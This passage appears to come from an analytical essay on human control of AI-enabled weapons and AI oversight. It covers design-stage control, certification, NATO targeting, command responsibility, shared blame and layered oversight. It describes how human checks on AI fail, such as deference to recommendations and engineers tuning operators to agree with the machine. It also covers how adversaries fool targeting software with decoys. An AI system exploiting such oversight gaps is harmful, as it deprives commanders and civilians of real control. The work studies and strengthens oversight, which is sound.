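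Wood calls a system "will-extending" when its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and limits it accordingly. A system is "will-offloading" when people hand over their judgement to it. Wood's main example of the second kind is the decision-support system, because people who see a machine's recommendation first tend to defer to it. Such people "are not meaningfully controlling anything", Wood writes, even when they make every final choice. This distinction reverses the usual ranking of systems by human involvement, because a weapon that nobody supervises may be under human control, while a tool that only gives advice may weaken human control.

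Wood also rejects part of the tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons. A thermostat does not respond when a sick colleague who needs a warmer room is coming to visit, but its owner still controls it. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, though with criminal negligence. Control in this sense identifies who is responsible for a weapon, but it does not guarantee the safety of civilians, which depends on how carefully that person uses the weapon. Wood accepts this and says that other legal and moral principles may still forbid particular weapons or uses.

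The two kinds of system are also less distinct than Wood suggests. Wood argues that users of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement before launch, whereas users of a decision-support system become involved after it has produced a recommendation. That describes a careful user, but a hurried officer could accept the weapon's default settings as readily as another officer accepts a recommendation. A decision-support system might also have proposed the grid square, in which case the officer offloaded that decision before using the weapon to extend it.

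Wood's argument assumes that states act in good faith, and it requires narrow limits on area and time. It does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field, because users could no longer foresee what those weapons would do.

Older weapons show why the time limit matters. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, treats anti-personnel landmines and "signature" drone strikes as precedents for autonomous weapons. A landmine can still explode as the soldier who buried it intended after the war is over and nobody intends it any longer. In signature strikes, American forces attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. Somebody had approved the pattern in advance, as somebody would approve the rule for white vans.

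### Certification and the illusion of control

Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she argues that an operator facing time pressure and too much information is very far from having meaningful control. She wants people to establish instead, before a weapon is used, that it makes fewer mistakes than a human would.

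According to Cummings, autonomous weapons can already hit fixed, well-mapped targets that people have chosen beforehand, and they go wrong mainly when someone supplies bad information. They were not ready for changing environments when Cummings wrote. Even for fixed targets, certifying the weapon is not enough. A perfectly certified missile would still have hit the Minab school because the mistake was in the database, so an army would have to certify the whole process that produces targets.

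Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, makes three arguments against relying on a person's approval, one of which is that some systems work better without it. Ship defences have to act faster than people can, and hundreds of drones that share information may behave in ways no operator can follow.

Engineers test the software and its operators together, and when the operators reject too many correct outputs, the engineers change the display or the training. Davidovic imagines a system that identifies targets more accurately than people do. Test staff distrust it whenever a target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The engineers remove this detail from the screen, and the staff then approve more of the correct identifications. Accuracy rises, but the engineers have adjusted the operators to agree with the machine, and in the field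 the removed detail might be a real school bus.

Davidovic's remaining argument is moral, and it is the main reply to people who want a human to decide each killing. Davidovic does not reject human judgement, but worries that a pretence of control distracts people from better safeguards, including a decision not to use AI at all for some purposes. Commanders can exercise judgement before a system is used. The American naval defence system Aegis, which can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, lets a commander choose in advance how much autonomy it will have against each type of threat. Commanders can set similar limits for a mission through written orders called advance control directives, which fix what a system may do.

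### Reviews, tests and acquisition rules

Control exercised before use has to be checked before use. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. After a legal review, a state can prohibit a weapon or restrict its use. But the review covers how forces will normally use the weapon, so it can't establish whether a particular attack is lawful.

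The Pentagon has recently made some reviews faster. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of weapons against drones, and issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. Approvers must treat delay as an operational risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

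Reusing a review saves time and is often sensible, particularly for weapons that attack objects, but it depends on somebody noticing when conditions have changed. A weapon that passed review at a desert base poses a different risk beside a city airport, even in the same configuration. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. This makes people accountable for refusals but also gives them a reason to approve. The memo does not change the rules on when forces may use these weapons.

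Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, foresees AI determining what to hit, but said in May 2026 that people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). That confidence has to come from testing. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly attacks in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need about 300 trials with no wrongful attacks. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 such trials. The results hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

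The Pentagon's summary of Directive 3000.09 calls for a weapon to have shown its performance "under realistic conditions". The 2023 text also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or ask an operator. Some causes of failure are hard to reproduce on a test range. The 2012 version listed coding errors, lost communications, enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain as causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

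Combat gives the most realistic evidence of how a system performs. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two officials say that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to buy in quantity, and that nobody will declare a system ready on paper. But evidence from combat comes after the system has been used on people, and a count of destroyed targets does not show how many were harmless.

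The rules for buying software should turn these principles into checks. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They followed two hypothetical systems through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. One was an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator, and the other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

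For the targeting system, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and much of it was in supplementary documents that a programme office might overlook. Guidance was partial on data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance after release, and human oversight. No rule specified when a decline in performance should trigger retraining or a new approval, so a team might treat a substantially changed model as an ordinary update. The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which has fixed logic and reproducible results.

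Lugo and Davis found that the pathway's core instruction has no fixed mechanism for verifying, before development begins, that human oversight is technically possible. Responsible-AI policies call for such oversight, but the pathway requires neither an oversight plan nor a review to confirm it. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for force. If no official has to check the design, programme offices could interpret that requirement in different ways.

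The study is limited because one analyst made all the ratings, both programmes were hypothetical, and a good office may do more than the documents require. Even so, the gap matters more to design-stage control than to the loop models, because design-stage control has nothing else to rely on if the design goes unchecked.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes updating the definition in regulation so that software that combines sensor data and selects targets counts as part of a weapon system in its own right. This could bring tools such as Maven under the directive's senior review, which does not now cover them, but also require many more reviews.

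### The case for a person at the point of action

A person at the point of action is most valuable when something happens that nobody planned for, such as a surrender. The law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at a small unarmed drone that the American battleship *Wisconsin* used to direct its guns. The people watching the drone's video understood what the soldiers meant, although nobody had designed the drone to accept a surrender.

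Defenders of advance limits can propose that autonomous weapons attack only vehicles, but this wouldn't remove the problem of surrender, because tank crews surrender too. A tank with its engine running sounds the same whether or not its crew is standing in the hatch with raised hands. Engineers could train a weapon to recognize some signs of surrender, but it would still miss the ones they had not thought of. People may also refuse a surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published, an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the men.

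Civilians may also arrive after the limits are set. The First Additional Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, a duty that Hua (2020) connects with meaningful human control over weapons that learn. Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that users should take greater precautions as the interval before impact grows. This works when the interval is short. But when a weapon searches for hours, as the Harpy can, a person watching may see a family drive into the area. To stop the attack, that person needs a working link and enough time, which are often missing.

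People have a different advantage when an adversary uses deception. Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers trained a robot's software to detect approaching people. Eight US Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Its software had learned what walking people look like, but a human guard would have been suspicious of a moving cardboard box.

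People can be fooled too, as when Serbian forces used decoys to draw NATO bombs in Kosovo in 1999. But a trick that fools software, such as the cardboard box, works against every copy until developers learn of it and train the software to recognise it. An enemy who knows the rule for white vans can also repaint his own van or lure the system into attacking someone else's.

Davidovic doubts the moral claim that a person should decide each killing, whatever the error rates. Suppose one operator attacks a man because he is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Another operator draws a box on a map and tells a defence system to attack everyone in it who meets the same description. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two, and thinks any difference must come from which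 method works better.

However, the description was complete only for the man an operator saw. The operator also saw that he was not wounded or surrendering, and could have spared him for a reason not on the list. Nobody considers the people in the box this way. Adding conditions to the description can restore this consideration, but somebody must think of them beforehand.

Some people argue that a human must decide on each killing. Artillery and bombs have always killed people whom no one considered individually, so this requirement would make much of ordinary war wrong unless it applied only to weapons that select their own targets. Meeting it would also take far more than an approval step, since an officer who spends twenty seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly considered him.

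Suppose a base defence system would wrongly kill two people a year if it ran without approval and five if a person approved each shot. Davidovic's reasoning favours running it without approval. Those who believe every victim is owed a human decision would have to explain why that justifies three more deaths a year. No army has published figures showing whether requiring approval ever increases wrongful deaths this much.

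## Control through military command and shared responsibility

Limits on a weapon have little effect unless someone has the authority to set, enforce and change them. In the armed forces, that authority runs through the chain of command. Some writers on targeting argue that armed forces have always controlled force this way, and that no pilot or gunner ever had full control alone. If so, a rule requiring one person to have full control of an AI-enabled weapon would set a standard that armed forces have never met.

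*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the fullest account. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar whose research the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned, studied NATO doctrine, took part in targeting courses and war games, and spoke with more than fifty practitioners.

### The pilot who never sees the target

Ekelhof's main example, in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), is an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a file containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended bombs, the expected harm to civilians and the weather forecast.

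The bombs steer themselves by GPS. The pilot flies within range of the compound, a computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses a switch. In this weather the pilot will probably see neither the compound nor anyone near it. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is legal, but relies on superiors to have done that and on the computer and guidance system to work.

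The pilot is in the loop, since no bomb falls until someone presses the switch. It is harder to say whether this is meaningful control. The pilot acts on a computer's cue, much like the person with the fire button in Article 36's example, but also knows what the weapon will do and what it should hit. Because many people share critical targeting decisions, Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask whether the military organisation controls them. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control" and returned to the subject in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

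NATO's targeting cycle shows where the decisions are made. It begins after the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, has decided to intervene and approved broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. The last column of the table below is an inference from Ekelhof's description.

| Stage | Who decides | What they control | The control survives AI if |
|---|---|---|---|
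| Objectives | Joint force commander, under political guidance | What the attacks are for, and how much civilian harm is acceptable | The objectives are specific enough to rule targets out |
| Target development | Analysts, legal and political advisers, a targeting board, the commander | Which sites go on the list | Analysts and lawyers can check sources beyond the software's summary |
| Weapon choice | Weapon planners | Type and number of weapons, estimated civilian harm | Planners can question and change the estimate's inputs |
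| Decision and assignment | Joint force commander | Final approval, and which force attacks | The commander hears the staff's doubts as well as their recommendation |
| Execution | Mission planners, pilot | Route, timing, release | Someone can still hold fire |
| Assessment | Analysts, sometimes teams on the ground | Whether the attack worked and was lawful | Somebody looks for harm the sensors missed |

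People exercise much of their judgement during target development, which can be finished before anyone has chosen a weapon. If the target is an oil refinery, for example, analysts must work out which part to hit, because the wrong choice could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant. They also check that the intelligence is correct and that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law. A board then discusses the target, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it.

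There is some evidence that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft. Ekelhof cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses that found this in American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that states could in many situations lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if they followed steps similar to NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law treats human control more broadly, as "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war". Under this definition, almost any weapon an army has approved is under human control, even if the approval was careless.

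Ekelhof's account describes how armies work but doesn't show that they work well. The pilot's ignorance may be normal and still be a weakness. The account also mainly covers planned attacks. Defensive systems such as Patriot engage incoming threats without the elaborate process used for planned attacks, so distributed control offers much less reassurance about them.

### Which controls survive

Setting political and military objectives is the form of control least exposed to AI, because commanders can still decide what a campaign is for. But US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that people caught up in the daily rhythm of operations can lapse into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". A system that supplies targets faster makes this easier. NATO learned in Libya in 2011 that it could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. That shortage was a military problem,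 but it also limited how much an air force could bomb, and AI may remove that limit.

AI changes target development the most. One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of targeting. When Ekelhof was writing, people could process only 10 to 15% of the video that American drones collected. Software that searched the rest could improve human control by showing analysts things they would have missed. It could also keep target files current, which matters because a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre may have patients in it again a week later.

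The lawyer still has the formal role of judging whether a site is a lawful target, but the answer depends on facts that other people have gathered. If a program has selected and summarised those facts, the lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve a strike on a school. Weapon planners have more experience of this problem because they already used software to match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage.

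Replacing the pilot in Ekelhof's example would remove little control because the pilot could see almost nothing, but on a clear day it would remove the last person able to notice a family in the courtyard. Assessment after a strike may be the form of control that armies neglect most easily. A pilot's report often shows only where the bomb landed, and finding out who died can require people on the ground. Without that information, the people responsible for the earlier stages don't learn when the software was wrong.

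Ekelhof notes that each decision in the chain limits the later ones. The Minab school is a grim example, since the analyst's note about the site never reached the targeting database. Distributed control depends on people passing on what they know and on having enough people, which is a concern if tools such as Maven let armies shrink their targeting staff.

### The same compound without a pilot

Suppose an army attacks a similar compound with newer equipment. Software nominates the compound as a target, and an uncrewed aircraft takes the F-16's place. The aircraft uses its own software to find and destroy military trucks inside the walls. Jamming often cuts the radio link, so nobody can count on being able to stop it. While the aircraft circles, a civilian water tanker drives in to make a delivery. The aircraft mistakes it for a fuel truck and kills the driver.

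Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, would begin with the commander who sent the aircraft. Miller, a US Army lawyer, borrows from the rule of international law that makes commanders criminally liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Commanders control the operation, though not every pull of a trigger. Miller therefore defines meaningful human control as "the control necessary to facilitate responsible command". Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

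Miller applies this to an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Attack helicopters, whose crews are better at telling soldiers from civilians, would cover the towns. If the weapon needs human supervision near civilians, the commander must be able to set it beforehand to stop attacking if it loses its communications link.

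At the compound, the commander would have to ask how often the aircraft's software mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, find out when deliveries come, and block the road or choose another hour. Critics can say that this adds nothing new, because, as the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* points out, the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather relevant information. Miller would probably accept that, since the aim is to base the standard on existing law. The standard still usefully adds that engineers must build a weapon that lets commanders perform these duties.

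Miller's model does not specify how commanders should record their choices. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would prepare one with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that take weeks.

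The directive would describe the system and the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The commander who signs it would need detailed knowledge of the system. Senior commanders would work from a summary, but Devitt suggests they would accept ultimate responsibility. Partial or misleading information given before signing would undermine that responsibility, much as it undermines a patient's consent.

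If somebody drove a simulated tanker into the compound during the rehearsal, the team could add a rule against attacking vehicles that arrive after launch. If nobody thought of this case, the directive would be no better than having none when it occurred. Devitt warns that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change in ways the earlier conversations did not cover. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. But a doctor at the bedside can at least notice when the patient's situation differs from the one the directive describes.

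Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong word for autonomous machines because it implies micromanagement. In Australian military doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is the narrower task of making sure that others carry out orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines as the machines become more capable.

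If the order were to stop the compound's garrison from moving ammunition that night, a lieutenant who saw a water tanker would understand that destroying it would not serve that purpose. The aircraft has only its category of military trucks to go by, and the tanker fell into it. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. The larger difficulty is that a commander trusts a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant can ask questions and will have to answer for the result, while a machine cannot accept responsibility for the orders it carries out. The complaint about micromanagement is also only partly fair, since Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control does not require supervision of each action.

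Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data, the software design and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, where and for how long. Operators guide it, observe it and end engagements that go wrong. But according to the article, developers can make legal choices without noticing, commanders rarely know how a weapon will behave in every setting, and operators get tired or overloaded and may have the least control.

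In the tanker case, this division gives an investigator three questions to answer: whether the training data included civilian tankers, why the commander chose that hour, and whether an operator could have aborted the attack. It could also help before the strike, because developers who know that the operator may lose the link can design the aircraft to attack only vehicles it detected before launch.

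Such cooperation doesn't happen by itself. Under a related proposal, the people who plan attacks would help specify what the software must respond to, and the engineers would explain what it cannot do before anyone chose it for a mission. If a planner mentioned that civilian tankers supply most compounds in the region, for example, the engineers would test how the software responds to them. Investigators would examine the plan if the aircraft attacked something the plan allowed, and the design if it departed from the plan. The method suits fixed targets better than fighting in a town, where planners can foresee much less.

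*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes ways to keep human judgement active while the system runs. They include compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, model outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that auditors can check. Commanders would allow less autonomy when the risk is high, and operators would train both to use the software and to question its recommendations. The tanker's arrival could trigger a checkpoint, but with the link jammed no one would receive the request for a decision, so the aircraft would have to hold its fire. The paper reports no trial of these measures and does not name the officers who would run the checkpoints.

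### The problem of many hands

All these proposals share control among several people, which creates what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result.

The problem exists without AI. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off early without a full briefing, and equipment for sending data failed in flight. The targeting system pointed them to an open field, so they chose a nearby building that resembled the description of their target. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters, where staff had a list of protected sites that included the hospital but did not notice the match.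 The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

There were several checks that night, and each person could point to somebody else's mistake. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike.

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) replies that sharing responsibility need not dilute it. He describes a drone crew watching a man whom a soldier suspects of burying a bomb. An analyst studies the video and concludes that the soldier is right, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds that each is responsible for their own act, and that all are jointly responsible for the death because they knowingly worked towards the same end. Neither the operator nor the analyst can therefore avoid responsibility by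 pointing to what the other did.

Shared responsibility works for a crew whose members know what they are jointly doing, but less well for an engineer who built a tool for another purpose and has never heard of the mission. If software replaces the analyst, it cannot take over the analyst's share of responsibility, because it has no understanding of right and wrong and nobody can punish it.

Seumas Miller argues that institutions can create responsibilities by redesigning people's roles. For example, an army could appoint an officer to certify that the aircraft's software is fit for attacking vehicles inside compounds, with the power to refuse. If the test data contained no tankers, that officer would have to explain why they signed. This closes a gap in responsibility only if the officer has the time and information to do the job; otherwise, the army has only chosen in advance who will take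 the blame.

Seumas Miller also argues that a team may not use weapons that nobody can override, which would rule out the aircraft at the compound whenever its link failed. Miller prefers a weapon that waits for approval wherever it works, but accepts that a supervised one may be justified against, for example, a mass of incoming enemy aircraft, when people cannot judge each attacker but can decide whether to start or stop the defence. The commanders who choose a supervised weapon are jointly responsible for the outcome, good or bad.

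### What a commander can know

Command responsibility depends on knowledge, which AI systems can make hard to get. Matthew Miller argues that commanders still have a duty to look for information that is reasonably available. They cannot use assurances from above as an excuse if they should have known that those were unreliable. A higher commander who passed on false information about the weapon's accuracy may be at fault instead.

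Matthew Miller accepts that a weapon may do something nobody could have foreseen, and compares this to a guided bomb that goes astray because of a technical fault. The commander would probably have broken no law, but would have to investigate. Miller says this excuse is available only once, because after the first accident the commander knows of the danger and can become criminally liable by continuing without trying to prevent another.

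The distinction is sensible but too simple for AI. Suppose tests show that the aircraft wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle in 1% of its engagements. Over 200 engagements, there is about an 87% chance of at least one wrongful attack. The commander cannot know which attack it will be, but can hardly call it unforeseeable. So the excuse should cover only kinds of failure that adequate testing did not reveal. A commander may also be able to use it more than once, since a weapon that confused a tanker with a fuel truck in May might fail in an unrelated way in June, particularly after a software update.

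Investigators also need to find out why the aircraft attacked. Matthew Miller considers "understandable AI" essential for this, and says that without it commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. That may rely too heavily on explanations, which can mislead. Investigators could learn a good deal by keeping the sensor data and running the same software on altered versions of it, for instance with the tanker a different colour or parked elsewhere. If these tests show when the error occurs, a commander can avoid those conditions without knowing how the network works. If they don't, the commander should restrict the weapon severely or stop using it, as Miller suggests.

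The model's legal basis is also weaker than it appears. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, holds commanders responsible for crimes their forces commit. A machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot intend anything. If no person committed one, there may be nothing for the commander to have prevented or punished, so lawmakers might have to extend the rule. Even with human troops, distance can make convictions difficult. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had taken too little account of how hard it was for him to investigate troops in a foreign country.

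### Whether people in the chain can refuse

Shared control protects people only if somebody in the chain will stop a bad attack. Seumas Miller says analysts must give independent assessments, and operators should not fire if the attack would be unlawful or if there is too little time to consult the commander. But armies train people to obey, and an officer who delays an attack may have to explain the delay.

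The law recognises a narrow duty to refuse unlawful orders. Under the Rome Statute, soldiers can sometimes plead that they followed an order, but only if they did not know it was unlawful and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but a person who receives only a set of coordinates can learn almost nothing from them about whether an attack is lawful. Ekelhof reports that on missions against targets that appear at short notice, pilots may not even know what type of target they are attacking. Pilots in that position have a right to refuse but lack the information to decide whether they should.

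Devitt adds that people overseeing machines that act too fast for them to follow may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, so that they can't be blamed for what they did. The Pentagon increases the pressure by requiring a signed explanation whenever somebody rejects a counter-drone request.

One remedy is to make pauses routine. The targeting board's commander can already suspend a target without rejecting it, for example because the intelligence is too weak. Armies could similarly let the analyst and the pilot send a case back with a question, which would not accuse anyone of giving an unlawful order. They could also count these pauses, since a unit that never sends a case back may not be checking. The pauses would cause delays, and some targets would escape.

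Mission command may help too, because it expects subordinates to depart from a plan when the situation changes. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to a British disaster. But obedience also restrains soldiers who want to attack without permission, and a commander can hardly enforce limits on a weapon if operators feel free to ignore them.

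### Grading the blame

The law need not choose between convicting one person of a war crime and letting everybody go. It can match the consequences to what each person knew and did. For the commander who sent the aircraft to the compound, the grades might look like this:

| What the commander knew | Fault | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing gave no hint of the danger, and the commander took precautions | None, an honest mistake | No punishment, but a duty to investigate and prevent a repeat |
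| A test report described the problem, but the commander did not read it | Negligence | Discipline, or a national offence such as dereliction of duty |
| The commander read the report and sent the aircraft at delivery time anyway | Recklessness | Possibly a war crime, depending on the court |
| The commander knew the tanker was civilian and wanted it destroyed | Intent | A war crime |

Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that reckless attacks on civilians could be war crimes, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The same degrees of fault would apply to an officer who certified the software, an engineer who left tankers out of the test and an operator who ignored a warning.

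Grading still does not cover cases where many people each made a small mistake and none was badly at fault, as may have happened at Kunduz. Seumas Miller suggests that a whole unit could be criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates. Liability might extend to members who failed to prevent or report what others did. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so unit liability would need new law. It would also give members a reason to hide one another's mistakes, because reporting an error could make them all liable.

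Compensation can fill more of the gap because it does not require a guilty individual. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 for "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody had committed a crime. This would give the tanker driver's family a claim and the army a financial reason to fix the software. The payments would have to be large enough to matter. After Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed.

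Both punishment and compensation depend on establishing who knew what, and when. Decision logs and signed directives would help, but the armed force that carried out the attack usually holds those records and conducts the first investigation.

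## Control through several layers of oversight

An armed force that investigates its own attack is unlikely to judge its own logs impartially, so several proposals assign the review to people who do not operate the system. These reviewers work more slowly than an operator, but they see many cases instead of one, and some of them work for a different employer.

### One missed bleed

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two layers. The task layer consists of a job such as reading a scan, the AI system that helps with it, the people who use the system, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own people, tools and rules. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risks, decide whether to act, and intervene if needed. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a sign-off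 that never changes an outcome would not qualify.

The oversight layer can be divided into at least three parts. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for brain bleeds on head CT scans. Suppose a patient moves during the scan, a known cause of errors, and the tool marks the scan as clear although it shows a small bleed.

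| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | The radiologist who reports the scan | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies |
| What they see | The scan, the tool's output, the patient's history | Alert rates, overrides, discrepancies, incident reports | Audit findings, reports of serious harm, patients' legal claims |
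| What they can change | This patient's diagnosis | The tool's settings or training, the patients it covers, whether the hospital suspends it | Whether and on what conditions anyone may use the tool |
| How soon | While reading the scan | Weekly or monthly, or after an incident | At periodic audits, or after a serious incident |

Only the radiologist can help this patient in time. If they spot the bleed, they can ignore the tool, alert the neurosurgeons and report the discrepancy. On its own, that report looks like bad luck, but some weeks later the safety team may notice that such reports cluster among patients who moved during the scan, and tell radiologists to disregard the tool for blurred scans. If the same product fails in several hospitals, a regulator can restrict its approval. The safety team and the regulator can change later decisions but not the one that went wrong, a limit Baum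 and Laux observe in asynchronous oversight.

If the radiologist also misses the bleed, there is no discrepancy with the tool to report. News of the error then reaches the slower layers only if the patient gets worse and somebody traces the cause back to the scan. These layers therefore get the best information about errors that the radiologist has already caught.

The real-time layer may also provide less oversight than it appears to. Gaube and colleagues treat the layers as roles, and here the radiologist who uses the tool also oversees it, so no second person looks at the scan.

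Patterns also take time to emerge. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 heads a month, 50 of them show bleeding, and the tool normally misses 5% of the bleeds, or two to three a month. After a software update it misses 10%, or five a month. One month with five misses is weak evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce at least that many in about one normal month in ten. After four months the total would be about 20 instead of 10, which would hardly ever happen by chance, but by then the tool would have missed about ten more bleeds than usual. Detecting the change even this soon assumes that somebody found and recorded every miss.

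Hospital reporting systems capture only a small part of what goes wrong. In a 2011 study by David Classen and colleagues, reviewers found 354 cases of harm by searching 795 patient records from three American hospitals for warning signs, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4. In 2012 inspectors at the US health department estimated that such systems captured about 14% of the harm to hospital patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. A systemic layer of oversight can therefore find many times more errors by searching for them than by relying on voluntary reports.

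Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the CT tool. This helped them spot unclear duties, such as in the hiring case, where two designated overseers might each have left a problem to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template make fewer errors.

### Checks on the overseers

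The people in the slower layers can fail too. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and asks how institutions can limit the damage. Some overseers, such as doctors and content moderators, influence a decision as it is made, while others, such as auditors and appeal bodies, correct it afterwards. The two groups need different skills. For example, a hospital's AI auditor may need to know statistics more than medicine.

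Laux's answer comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and divided powers protect citizens who decide to trust a government, in case it proves unworthy. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight:

- **Justification:** an organisation shows that its overseers can do the job, preferably with test results.
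- **Periodic mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on repeat business from one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people judge a case, which dilutes the influence of a biased or corrupt one.
- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body has a monopoly, and others with similar expertise can check it.
- **Accountability:** people affected by a decision can complain, appeal or sue.
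- **Transparency:** the public can see whether human involvement is real and how well overseers perform.

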